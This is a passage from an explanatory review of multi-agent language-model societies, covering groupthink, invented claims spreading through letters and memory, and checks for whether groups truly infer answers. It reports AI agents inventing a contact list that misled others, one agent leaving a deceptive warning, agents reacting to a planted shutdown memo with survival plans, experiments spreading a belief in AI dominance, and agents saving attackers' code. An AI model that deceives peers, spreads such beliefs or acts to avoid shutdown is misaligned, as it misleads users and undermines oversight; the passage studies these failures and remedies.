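Mansuri and colleagues tested nine models, most of them recent, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They compared groups given no special instruction with groups told to be honest or to value cohesion. As the theory predicts, the further a group's withholding rate was above the critical value, the less the group gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but not clearly on questions whose answers combine several documents.

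One experiment tested whether withholding causes the loss by controlling it directly in four models. When the program replaced every public answer with the majority's, discussion produced almost no gain. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the score counts public answers and the program had just made them copies of the earlier majority. The opposite test, in which the program published each agent's private answer instead of its public one, is more informative. Only GPT-4o-mini improved, and the other three models already gave the same answer in private as in public.

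For these newer models, "withholding" is a misleading name for most of the cases counted under it. The count includes every agent that publicly joined the majority, even if new evidence had changed its mind. In models that reason before they answer, the private answer had usually moved to the majority's as well, and the revealed findings usually supported the majority. These agents had changed their minds based on the incomplete evidence they could see, rather than hiding their disagreement.

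One reason it was incomplete is that the reasoning models mostly revealed findings that supported their own answer. GPT-4o-mini was the weaker model and used the decisive findings less well, but it revealed them more often and gained more from discussion. A group's accuracy is roughly the product of two rates: how often the revealed evidence is sufficient, and how often the group then answers correctly. If these are 80% and 50%, the group is right 40% of the time, but if they are 40% and 90%, it is right only 36% of the time.

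The theory also leaves out the main benefit of letters, which is that agents can share private findings. It tracks only whether answers are right or wrong, and it predicted too few recoveries from a wrong majority. The additional recoveries happened when agents revealed what they had found. The critical rate is therefore useful for comparing groups but not for predicting how often a particular group will be right.

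### Measuring groupthink in a whole group

The experiments so far measure single agents or count who agrees with whom. *GILCID*, a framework for studying groupthink among language-model agents, proposes five group-level measures. They cover groupthink and three related phenomena that psychologists have described in people: pressure to conform; group polarisation, in which discussion makes a group's position more extreme; and the spiral of silence, in which people who believe they are in the minority speak less, so their side looks smaller than it is.

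*GILCID* reports that groups of agents show conformity and groupthink much as human groups do, with systematic shifts in their decisions and stated positions. Task type, group size and the presence of authority all affect these shifts. The paper also proposes two remedies that don't require retraining the model.

The framework builds on the classical theory of groupthink, but some signs of groupthink can also appear in a group that reasons perfectly. For example, five agents might start from even odds, each with an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. If all five signals point to A, each agent's confidence in A should rise from 70% to 99% after it reads the others' letters. The evidence justifies this large shift towards an extreme. An agent may also be silent because it has nothing to add. Any measure of groupthink therefore needs an estimate of what the pooled evidence supports.

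### Telling deference from conformity

Whether an agent should give way depends on how the others reached their answers. Suppose an agent starts at even odds and its own instrument, which is right 70% of the time, reads "faulty". Two colleagues write "sound".

| Basis of the two letters | Correct chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| Each colleague has a separate instrument, also right 70% of the time | 30% |
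| Both are reporting the same instrument | 50% |
| Neither has any evidence | 70% |

In the first case, the agent should change its answer to "sound". In the last, it should stay with "faulty". A builder can give the same agent all three versions, changing only what the two answers are based on. An agent that puts the chance of a fault at 30% each time is only counting how many agents hold each answer, while one that stays at 70% each time is ignoring its colleagues' evidence.

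In a real discussion, the correct probability may be unknown, so the builder has to rely on signs of conformity or groupthink, all of which can have other causes.

| Sign of conformity | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| An agent's public answer matches the majority, but its private answer doesn't | The model's answers vary from call to call |
| Confidence rises in a round without new observations | The agents have understood the existing evidence better |
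| The result depends on the order of the letters or on the first answers | The evidence is evenly balanced |
| An agent sends only facts that support its own answer | It has no others |
| Nearly all votes go to one answer | The evidence is strong |

The last sign is the weakest, because landslide votes in the Mafia games were about equally common whether or not they were good evidence. Private answers are also less reliable than they seem, because they are just answers to another prompt. In Mansuri's study, the estimated internalisation rate depended on whether the program requested the private answer separately. Asking the same private question twice shows how much of a gap between public and private answers is random.

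In a more direct test, the program asks an agent the question again after the discussion, giving it all the observations from the letters but none of the recommendations, votes or confidence figures. If the answer changes, the recommendations were influencing the agent beyond the evidence that came with them. The new call should go to an agent with no memory of the discussion, because one that remembers the majority's answer may repeat it. This test can't detect evidence that nobody sent, so an agent can pass it even if the decisive facts stayed private.

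### Remedies and how well they work

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Mansuri and colleagues told agents to be honest even if that meant contradicting everyone, and added that "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement." Agents then joined the majority less often, and groups gained more from discussion. Telling agents to value cohesion had the opposite effect. Builders should therefore check existing prompts for phrases such as "work towards a consensus", which may do unintended harm.

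Agents also keep their answer more often when their evidence is decisive. They joined the majority least often on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out one of the answers, and most often on the medical cases, where even the crucial finding seems weak compared with the shared description. It may help to have an agent list the answers its observation rules out, although the study didn't test this.

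Turning off reasoning is a more surprising remedy. Mansuri and colleagues compared six models with reasoning on and off (or at its lowest level, for Gemini) on the job-candidate task. In all six, groups gained more from discussion with reasoning off or at its lowest. Agents were also less likely to adopt the majority's answer in private, and they corrected more mistakes. But a larger gain from discussion doesn't mean a better final answer on every task, and reasoning usually helps a single agent. Turning it off also doesn't address selective sharing of evidence. If a program makes every agent disclose all its observations first, the builder may be able to keep the benefits of reasoning.

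Only limited evidence supports mixing model families in a group. In one of Shehata and Li's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 87% of the time when the five supposed reviewers came from different model families, and 64% when all five were Gemini models. The order of the names also mattered, as GPT-5.4 scored 37% when Claude came before GPT in the prompt and 61% when GPT came first. AlphaSignal suggests removing model names, changing the order of reviewers between tests, and having each agent work out its answer before it sees the others' answers. Shehata and Li didn't test these measures, but the first two take almost no effort.

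Having agents answer before they read each other's answers protects only the first vote. In later rounds, a wrong initial majority can still win them over, or a cascade can begin. A program can reduce this risk by holding back all recommendations until every agent has read the others' observations. It should also save each agent's first answer. If the group later agrees on a different answer, the user can then look for the observation that changed the agents' minds, and be suspicious if there isn't one.

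## Tracing invented claims that become shared beliefs

An invented observation is no use, even if it changes the agents' minds. Language models sometimes state claims as fact without support from anything they observed or were told. Most papers call this "hallucination", though some researchers call it "confabulation".

In the model letter from hall 2, the writer reported having heard that the instrument in hall 3 reads "faulty". Suppose that the agent in hall 3 never looked at its instrument and made the reading up. If the agents are less careful than the model letter, the claim could travel like this:

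| Where the claim appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| Letter from hall 3 to hall 2 | "My instrument reads faulty." |
| Letter from hall 2 to hall 1 | "The instruments in halls 2 and 3 read faulty." |
| Notes of the agent in hall 1 | "Halls 1, 2 and 3: faulty." |
| Letter from hall 1 to hall 2, a day later | "My records confirm the reading in hall 3." |

Only the first agent invented anything. The second didn't mention that it was repeating a letter, the third saved the claim next to a genuine reading of its own, and the claim then came back to hall 2 as a confirmation. The inspection and the two genuine readings justify a 64% chance of a fault. The invented reading raises this to 81%, and if the agent in hall 2 counts the confirmation as another reading, its estimate rises to 91%.

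### Inventions and misreadings

An early experiment shows how a group of agents can come to share things its members made up. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024) put ten agents running Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on an empty grid of 50 by 50 squares. The agents started without personalities or memories. In each of 100 steps, every agent wrote a message to any agents within five squares, then updated a summary of its situation from its old summary and the messages it had received, and chose where to move.

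Although the grid was empty, one cluster of neighbouring agents wrote about caves and hills, and another wrote about treasure and trees. Invented words spread easily in this set-up because a word in a message can enter the reader's summary, which shapes the reader's next message.

The difference between the clusters suggests that agents picked up the words from each other. But copies of one model can also come up with the same word independently, and an agent that writes "cave" doesn't necessarily believe there is one. The agents' hashtags are clearer evidence of copying. Agent 0 introduced three of them in the first step, including "#cooperation". Its neighbour adopted them, and so did another agent that joined the cluster later. Takata and colleagues think the inventions keep conversation going and make it more varied, which is a reasonable view in a study of how individuality develops,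 but such inventions would harm a society that has to find the truth.

In the AI Village, a long-running public experiment, each agent had its own computer and internet access, and all of them shared a group chat. OpenAI's model o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that it was real, which derailed the group for eight hours. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the agents ran for two hours every weekday at first and later for four, so this was two to four days of work. Asking o3 for the list would probably have exposed the mistake, even though a figure as exact as 93 gives the impression that somebody has counted. The organisers eventually removed o3 from the village.

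Misreadings can spread in the same way. In Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players with hidden roles try to find out who is evil, Claude agents from 2024 and 2025 adopted wrong rules or faulty reasoning in several games without questioning them. Sometimes they did so because they trusted a player who had proved to be on their side, though such a player can still misread a rule. Some misunderstandings came from single words such as "dead", since dead players in this game still take part. Copies of one model are likely to misread the same words, so another copy may not notice the error.

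If writers sometimes invent readings, a letter is weaker evidence than the instrument it reports. Suppose an instrument is right with probability q, the writer invents the reading with probability c, and invented readings say "faulty" and "sound" equally often. A letter that reports "faulty" should then multiply the odds of a fault by

((1 − c)q + c/2) / ((1 − c)(1 − q) + c/2)

With an invention rate of 5%, a letter about an instrument that is right 70% of the time has a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.3, which hardly matters. For an instrument that is right 99.9% of the time, the factor drops from 999 to about 38. Even a perfect instrument can't raise it above 39. Having a program copy the readings into letters therefore helps most with the most reliable instruments.

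### Which ideas spread, and how far

How far an idea spreads depends on its content, the model and who can write to whom. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this with ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. Six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. One had instructions to spread a belief and could only send direct messages. The other five had ordinary programming instructions.

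The researchers first had another language model rewrite the spreading agent's instructions over several generations, guided by how well each version spread. At the end of a run, each agent could write in its memory file one last time before losing its context. A model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file clearly argued for the belief and scored 3.

Two of the beliefs, that people should protect whales and that the welfare of AI systems matters, were mostly benign. The other two were harmful: that AI systems should dominate humans, and that one country should dominate the world. Harmful beliefs generally spread less. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The Haiku agents did, however, readily adopt the belief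 about protecting whales. In one run, an agent that had started with ordinary instructions began sending the others messages about a whale project.

Some models therefore resisted harmful content, but not outside ideas in general. An invented instrument reading doesn't look harmful, so this resistance probably wouldn't stop it. In other ways, the experiment exaggerates the danger, because an ordinary false claim hasn't been selected over generations for its ability to spread and doesn't include a request to pass it on. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited.

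The network made a large difference. In a second arrangement, the infected agent could write to only one other agent, which could write to the rest. Few agents adopted the beliefs, because the agent in the middle usually didn't pass them on effectively. This may be partly because the instructions had evolved in groups where the infected agent could write to everybody. Limiting correspondence can also slow true reports, as it did for requests in the inbox simulation that had to pass through other agents.

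Papadopoulos and colleagues also let agents meet briefly in a chain, with each agent losing its context between sessions. Ideas survived the loss of context if agents wrote them into memory or configuration files with an instruction to pass them on. Agents without a task or an identity of their own were more susceptible to these ideas.

A factual claim can pass intact through a chain of retellings while its source gets lost. If each writer has an 80% chance of mentioning where the claim came from, and nobody can restore a missing source, the source survives five retellings only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). When the source is lost, the last reader has a clear statement but can't tell whether it began as an observation or a guess.

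### What an agent finds in its memory

A saved claim can gain authority simply because the agent finds it in its own notes. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent in the AI Village that wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." A note that reads "93 contacts" looks the same whether the agent counted the contacts or got the number from another agent.

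Notes can also outlast their authors. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes TerraLingua, a simulated world where agents move around a grid, collect energy and eventually die. They can leave written artifacts that later agents read and extend. These artifacts helped agents find food and routes, but a reader can't ask a dead author what a note was based on. The Mafia players who inherited strategy notes were in a similar position.

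One agent left an artifact called "FoodWarning1" to steer others away so that it could collect the nearby food without competition. Its explanation shows that it meant to deceive, but not that any other agent believed the warning. Another artifact, the "Energy Sharing Hub", was described as transferring 10 units of energy when activated. Since the artifacts are texts, it may have transferred nothing, even if its author meant well. A third recorded that "Being8" was moving west at step 3. This is a better model for a note because a reader can see who it concerns and judge whether it is out of date.

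### A forged memo in seven towns

Emergence AI, a New York company, tested what agents do with a false claim that seems to come from an authority. Its *Emergence World* presents a platform where agents run continuously for weeks in a shared environment. The company released the results of a second experiment on the platform in September 2026. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) reports that the experiment began with eight identical towns of ten agents each. Seven towns each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash or DeepSeek v4 Pro, and the eighth mixed models. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the Grok town died out on the fourth day, leaving seven.

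On the tenth day, all agents received a memo in the name of the town's administration. It claimed that human legislators were planning to shut down the leading AI systems, including the town itself. The agents had access to daily news, but in every town they began to act before anyone checked the claim. Press reports give times for three of the towns.

| Town | Response to the memo | Correction |
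|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Survival plans within minutes, first constitutional amendment after 78 minutes | Nobody checked the memo |
| DeepSeek | Action before checking | Published after 2 hours 45 minutes |
| Claude | Action before checking | Published after two days |

The memo was planted, but the Gemini agents invented a parallel world that they could copy themselves into to survive the shutdown. They agreed to move there together at eight in the evening. No such world existed, and nobody tried to build one. Over the following days, the agents passed five more amendments and voted unanimously to dissolve the town's bank.

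The DeepSeek town is the more troubling case because its agents responded correctly, if a little late. They looked for the law, found that it didn't exist, and published a correction. But Qubit reports that over the next five days the agents still referred to the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, 56 of them from the agent that had posted the correction. This is probably because the memo had already led to many letters and notes, which remained in the agents' contexts and outnumbered the correction, though the reported figures don't establish this. In the Claude town, the correction arrived after the agents had spent two days building on the false claim.

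Emergence ran each town only once, so the towns show what can happen but not how often, and the differences between them could be due to chance rather than the models. It was also fairly reasonable for the agents to believe the memo at first, since it came from an apparent authority through a channel they used every day. The experiment shows how agents act on a claim and what happens after a correction, but not how a claim spreads from one agent to the rest, because they all received the memo at the same time. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents also accepted false information from each other without verifying it.

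An earlier attack on the same towns shows that recognising a bad message may not be enough. From the fourth day, the agents received messages that promised free credits and supplied harmful code. Inc. Russia reports that agents in all seven remaining towns recognised the danger and warned the others. Even so, three agents in the Mistral town saved the code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation. In the Gemini town, an agent found the attackers' link in an old message 46 hours after the attack ended and tried to open it again. No town removed the material afterwards.

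### When nobody replies

A false claim can also survive because nobody answers it. This seems to be the normal condition on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million agents, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, used to find out whether collective intelligence arises from numbers alone. They define a group as collectively intelligent if it does better than its best member would alone:

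g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is agent i's result on task x when it works alone, and g is the group's result when its members interact in pattern I. If the agents never read each other's posts, they are just n separate agents, however capable each is.

The researchers added agents that looked like ordinary members and posted tasks with known answers. The tasks included very difficult exam questions, problems that required combining information from several contributors, and simple exercises such as counting in sequence. On the exam questions, the network did far worse than a single leading model. Most of the problems that required combining information and most of the counting exercises got no reply. Across the platform, discussions rarely went beyond a single reply.

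The agents that replied often combined the scattered information correctly, so the failure came mostly from agents not replying rather than from poor reasoning. This fits the HiddenBench result that agents can use facts once somebody has disclosed them. Unlike members of a society built for a task, MoltBook's members have no obligation to read or answer anything.

If a post making a false claim gets no replies, nobody has corrected the claim, but nobody has repeated it in a reply either. Some agents may still have read the post and saved it. A builder should not treat a lack of objections as confirmation. A program can ask each recipient of an important claim to answer "I checked this", "I have other evidence" or "I have not checked this", and count only the first two as reasons to raise or lower confidence in the claim.

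### Remedies and the evidence for each

**A warning in the instructions.** In *Mind Viruses*, a short warning about self-propagating ideas made agents almost completely immune to them. This is the best-tested remedy for the spread of ideas between agents, and it is very easy to add. But it probably works because agents can recognise such ideas, for instance when they include a request to pass them on. An invented reading from hall 3 has no such feature, so a builder shouldn't expect a warning to work as well against it.

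**Recording sources.** A program can refuse to accept a claim as "observed" unless the letter cites an entry in an instrument's record or a tool's output. The agent in hall 3 had no entry to cite, so the program would have rejected its claim. An agent could still misread a genuine record. In a game with written rules, players could be required to quote the rule they rely on, so that others can check the wording. That seems a sensible precaution against the errors in Blood on the Clocktower, but it still needs testing.

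Even when every report of a claim names its source, readers may count the reports as separate evidence, as with newspaper reprints of one wire story. A program should therefore combine reports with the same origin before an agent reads them.

**Marking hearsay.** The model letter has separate entries for what the writer observed and what it heard. In the Claude town, the agents developed a related custom without being asked. They put their own names to claims and took responsibility for them, which they called "name-first", an expression they used 1,065 times. So agents can adopt such conventions, but there is no sign that this one protected them from the memo. Readers can see from a name whom to ask, but not whether that agent saw something or only heard about it. A label marking a claim as observed or heard also has to stay with the claim when an agent saves it or passes it on, which is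 easier to guarantee if a program copies both.

**Assigning a checker.** The DeepSeek town shows that agents can refute a false claim if some of them look for evidence outside the group. A checker that only rereads the letters will find the claim repeated many times and may mistake the repetition for support. It should start without the discussion in its context and check the claim against the original source. Using a different model as the checker may also help, since a copy of the agents' model could repeat the same misreading.

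Other towns had words for such work. Agents in the mixed town used "cold read" for an outsider's check that settles a dispute, and those in the GPT town used "clean null" for a search that demonstrably found nothing. Agents may have started using some of these words only after the memo. Having a word for a check doesn't ensure that somebody carries one out in time. The DeepSeek agents took more than twice as long to publish their correction as the Gemini agents took to change their constitution. For decisions that are hard to reverse, a program should therefore delay the vote until the checker has reported.

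**Withdrawing a claim from memory.** A correction is one more message, and an agent may read it alongside dozens that repeat the error. A program could handle a withdrawal in five steps:

1. It gives every factual claim a number when an agent first makes it, and stores the claim with its source.
2. It requires letters and notes that use the claim to include this number.
3. If a check fails, it marks the claim as withdrawn wherever the number appears, and adds the reason.
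4. It tells everyone who received the claim.
5. It lists the conclusions that rest on the claim and asks their authors to work them out again.

Marking a claim is safer than deleting it, because if the program removes every trace, the same claim can return in a late letter and look new. The fifth step matters because conclusions can survive the claim they came from. In the Gemini town, withdrawing only the memo would have left the imaginary refuge and six constitutional amendments in place.

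The evidence for this procedure is indirect. The DeepSeek agents kept referring to a threat they had refuted, and the Gemini agent went back to a link that others had identified as dangerous, but nobody tested whether a withdrawal would have prevented either. Emergence concludes that protection should be built into the system around the agents rather than depend on their judgement. Qubit points out that Emergence sells services based on this idea, but its towns do support the claim that agents can recognise a danger and still act as if they hadn't.

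The procedure will also miss claims that agents paraphrase without a number, so the program should search old letters and notes for close matches. In the example of the three halls, it would find "Halls 1, 2 and 3: faulty" in the notes from hall 1 and mark the third reading as withdrawn. The agents could then recalculate from the inspection and the two genuine readings, and the chance of a fault would return to 64%.

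## Checking that the group inferred its answer

A group can believe a false claim and still answer correctly if the question doesn't depend on that claim. It can also be right without using its evidence, because the model memorized the answer in training or can guess what result the experimenter expects. So a correct answer is only weak evidence that the agents inferred it from each other's observations.

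### Right answers from a wrong picture

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, compared groups' answers with their understanding of the situation. Their benchmark, OffQuery, has 1,310 medical cases and 93 situations from real disasters, each with a multiple-choice question. In a medical case, all the agents know basic facts such as the patient's age and main complaint. The other information is divided by type, so one agent may have the laboratory results and another the medical history. Medical cases have seven or eight agents on average, and disasters five or six.

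Wan and colleagues then gave one agent an invented private report that pointed to a particular wrong answer, and added invented details that favoured the same answer to the shared information.

Each group gets three scores. The first is whether it identifies the agent with the false report. The second is the accuracy of a written description of the situation, which another agent compiles from the members' final opinions. GPT-4o checks this description against a list of single statements, and counts it as correct on each true statement it includes and each false one it leaves out. The third score is the usual one, whether the group's answer is right. The table gives averages over seven models and three sets of cases, including results for ReGround, a method Wan and colleagues propose.

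| Method | False report identified | Facts correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 14% | 43% | 65% |
| ReGround | 58% | 74% | 74% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 75% | 88% | 87% |

In the last row, the agent looked for the false report among all the private reports but answered the question from the true description. The 88% is the true description's score, so it is the practical maximum.

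After an ordinary discussion, groups identified the false report about as often as they would have by guessing. The procedure may partly explain this, because the agents had rewritten their opinions several times by then, and the false report may have blended into the others. The gap in accuracy between answers and facts is harder to dismiss. On one set of medical cases, GPT-5 groups chose the right answer 86% of the time, but only 33% of their facts were correct.

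To separate the causes, Wan and colleagues varied which information was reliable. These are the results for GPT-4o, now an old model, on the 587 medical cases it couldn't answer from the shared information alone.

| Private information | Shared information | Facts correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 58% | 80% |
| One false report | Reliable | 56% | 71% |
| Reliable | Partly false | 30% | 67% |
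| One false report | Partly false | 29% | 63% |

Even with no false information, the groups got only 58% of the facts right, so much of the loss comes from dividing the information. False shared information did the most further damage to the picture. Wan and colleagues conclude that the picture is a more sensitive sign of failure than the answer, but a single false private report barely changed the picture and still lowered the score for answers by nine points, probably because it was written to target the question.

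Groups often answered correctly despite believing something false, because the question didn't depend on it. False facts appeared in 61% to 72% of the explanations for wrong answers, but in only 14% to 19% of those for right answers. Wan and colleagues also took 100 medical cases in which the group answered correctly but still held false information, and asked for a full assessment with a diagnosis and next steps. In 43 of them, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the true description. Some of these inconsistencies could be ordinary variation, since two plans based on the same description may also differ. But if a society keeps its notes for the next task, false information in them should count as a failure even when the first answer was right.

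### How ReGround repairs the picture

ReGround settles conflicts between private reports before it uses the shared information. It works in three steps:

1. **Find the false report.** Each agent lists the facts in its private information. The system picks the two agents whose facts conflict most, collects evidence for and against each from the others, and marks the less well supported one as a suspect. After three rounds, it compares the three suspects with the facts from all the other agents, rejects the least consistent one and clears the other two.
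2. **Rebuild the picture.** The system splits the shared information into single facts and keeps only those that the trusted private evidence supports. It combines these with the trusted private facts into a new description.
3. **Answer the question** from this description alone.

ReGround improved all three scores for every model and every set of cases. With GPT-4o, it used 19,000 to 20,000 tokens per medical case, compared with 52,000 to 72,000 for ordinary discussion. The order of the steps seems to matter. In a separate test, agents gave worse answers when they saw false shared information before discussing their private reports than when they saw it afterwards. Seeing true shared information early helped little.

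ReGround depends on correctly identifying the unreliable agent. When Wan and colleagues specified which agent had the false report, GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder medical cases rose from 66% to 84%. The main test also suits ReGround unusually well, because exactly one agent is unreliable and the method looks for exactly one. In harder tests, where several agents had false information, it still raised performance from 45% to 61%. However, discarding every unsupported fact can also remove true ones. When the shared information was reliable, ReGround slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder cases, from 71% to 70%.

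In 20 of the 21 combinations of model and cases, a single agent that read all the original private reports identified the false one more often than ReGround did.

### When the model knows the answer or the purpose

A model may have seen a published task, or a discussion of it, during training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites audits that found such leakage in 1% to 45% of the material in popular question-answering benchmarks. Paraphrasing a task doesn't solve the problem, because a model can still recognise the content.

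A model can also know the experiment without knowing the particular task. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised this objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, which concerns the naming game by Ashery and colleagues, in which agents settled on a common letter. The game resembles coordination games that researchers have described many times, so the agents may have been reproducing a known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues accept that contamination is a real problem but deny that it explains their findings. Textbook knowledge could account for the agreement, but it is a poor explanation for the later finding that large groups can settle on an option that single agents don't prefer.

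The largest study of this problem is *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026), an audit of simulations that use agents to study social behaviour. The auditors registered their plan in advance and searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026. Three language models screened the 2,575 records, and their decisions matched those of human reviewers on 97 of 100 sampled records. The screening left 350 papers, containing 576 studies. The audit assessed each study on six criteria: whether its agents have different profiles, interact, remember, and are unaware of the study's purpose; whether its instructions avoid steering them; and whether its researchers compare the results with data from real people.

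Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, tested awareness by reading each study's instructions and trying to infer what the study was about. They were right in 65.2% of cases. They also judged that 50.6% of the instructions steered agents towards the expected result. This second figure is much less certain, because GPT-5.6 Terra found steering in 72% of the studies and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 27%, and the models agreed only moderately with human judges. Overall, 91.1% of the studies failed at least one criterion.

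An agent that recognises a purpose when asked to guess it may not change its behaviour because of it, so the researchers also reran five experiments with better designs.

| Reported effect | Change in the rerun | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news spreads | No instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Three agents form balanced friendships, such as two friends with a common enemy | Agents had different personalities and learned who liked whom by talking | Balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% |
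| Agents retell messages accurately | No instruction to be accurate | Meaning decayed faster |
| Agents follow the herd | Conversation replaced a count of the others' answers | Agents switched less often |
| A few agents collect many friends | Conversation replaced a list of friend counts | The effect remained |

The paper says that effects often vanished or reversed, but these results mostly show weaker effects, and they come from old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The friendship experiment gives the best evidence that awareness matters. In the original version, agents often cited the psychological theory the study was testing. Letting them talk made almost no difference until the researchers also varied their personalities and hid the study's purpose.

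Supporters of simulations reply that they can be useful without matching people closely. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that the remaining problems are tractable. According to Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, simulations could help researchers estimate how many people a study needs, although Anthis acknowledges that models give less varied answers than people and generalise poorly to new settings. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) argues that a simulation that reproduces a group's overall behaviour may help forecast that behaviour under similar conditions, even if its agents behave unlike individual people. The same simulation may be useless for explaining the behaviour or planning how to change it.

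A society built to diagnose faults doesn't have to resemble people, and the audit excludes studies concerned only with how groups of machines behave. Some of the practices the audit treats as flaws are useful in such a society. For example, an instruction to retell messages accurately spoils a study of rumours but helps agents pass on observations. Agents that already know the answer or the purpose of the test are still a problem, because that knowledge raises the score and won't be available when the society faces a new case.

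### Four checks

A builder can test for these problems with four checks, starting with the ones that most directly show whether the evidence matters.

The first check is to change the evidence so that a different answer is right. In the evacuation task, a builder can run all three versions and count the task as solved only when the group gets every one right. A group that always chooses North Hill then scores zero, and a group that guesses at random succeeds once in 27 attempts on average. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns that agents can behave plausibly without the right mechanism behind their behavior, and that such simulations may fail when conditions change.

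The answer should also stay the same when only the wording changes. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player can gain by betraying the other. When GPT-5.2 agents played each other, switching between two descriptions of the same strategic character cut their rate of cooperation from 98% to 23%. Against opponents with fixed strategies, the same rewording shifted cooperation by only 27 points on average. Interaction also magnified the effect for the Claude and Gemini models in the study but reduced it for DeepSeek, so a builder has to test the wording on the whole society and not just on one agent.

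The second check is to remove one private fact. The agent that held it should stay in the group and keep writing, so that nothing else changes. If the village leaders no longer know about the release of water from the dam, they have no good reason to rule out West City. A group that is just as sure of North Hill without this fact wasn't relying on it. The check is more exact when the builder can calculate the correct belief. If three instruments read "faulty", the chance of a fault is 81%, and it should fall to 64% when one of those readings is removed.

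This check also reveals tasks that don't need a group. GPT-4o answered 723 of the 1,310 OffQuery medical cases correctly from the shared information alone, before the false details were added. Guessing among four options would account for about 330 of these. In many of the others, removing a private fact might change nothing, and a right answer is weak evidence that the agents' letters helped.

The third check is to trace the reasons for each answer back to observations. Every agent lists the facts behind its answer, and a program looks up which agents received each fact and which letters carried it. A reason that can't be traced to any observation may come from training or be made up. The numbered claims described earlier make this search easier. The builder should also ask about observations that the question didn't require, since OffQuery shows that errors there can go unnoticed.

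This check can expose an unsupported answer, but it can't prove that an answer came from the evidence, because an agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Searching for suspicious words is even less reliable. *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of agents in simulated asset markets, searched 1,800 explanations by OpenAI's o3 for signs that it knew the original experiments with people. The word "laboratory" appeared 311 times, but o3 was using it to suggest ways of earning more. Names such as "Hommes", a researcher in that field, were rarer but stronger evidence that o3 knew the experiments. The researchers also asked the models directly, as Barrie and Törnberg recommend.

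Fourth, a single agent should get as much compute as the group. The group's total should include its letters, hidden reasoning, rejected drafts and any controller. GPT-4o used about 52,000 tokens in an ordinary OffQuery discussion of an easier medical case. If one reading of the full evidence takes 2,000 tokens, the same budget allows 26 readings and a vote, which makes the full-information baseline harder to beat. The silent baseline should get the same budget.

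### Counting societies, not agents

Suppose that 20 societies of ten agents each work on a task. In 14 of them, all ten agents end up with the right answer, and in the other six, all ten are wrong. The success rate is 70% whether one counts 14 of 20 societies or 140 of 200 agents, but the uncertainty is very different. A common formula for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

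where p is the success rate, n is the number of independent results, and z is 1.96.

| What is counted | n | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Societies | 20 | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| Agents | 200 | 0.63 to 0.76 |

The second interval is wrong because the formula requires independent results. The agents in one society have read each other's letters, and here any one agent's answer is enough to predict the other nine. If a single agent with the same computing budget is right 60% of the time, the second interval suggests that the societies are better, but the correct interval is too wide to tell. An interval as narrow as the second would require about 200 societies.

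In statistics, the unit of analysis is the thing one should count. Ye and colleagues use the whole simulation run, with 30 runs for each condition, and the reruns in *The PIMMUR Principles* that measured belief in fake news do the same. If the agents in a society disagree at the end, the builder can give each society one score, such as the proportion of agents who are right, and calculate the uncertainty from how much the scores vary between societies.

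Running each task both with and without letters makes a small number of societies more informative. For example, letters might correct the answer on eight of 20 tasks, make it wrong on one and make no difference on the other eleven. If letters had no effect, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 4%. The tasks have to be different, because 20 societies that all work on the evacuation of one village show only how well such societies handle that one evacuation.
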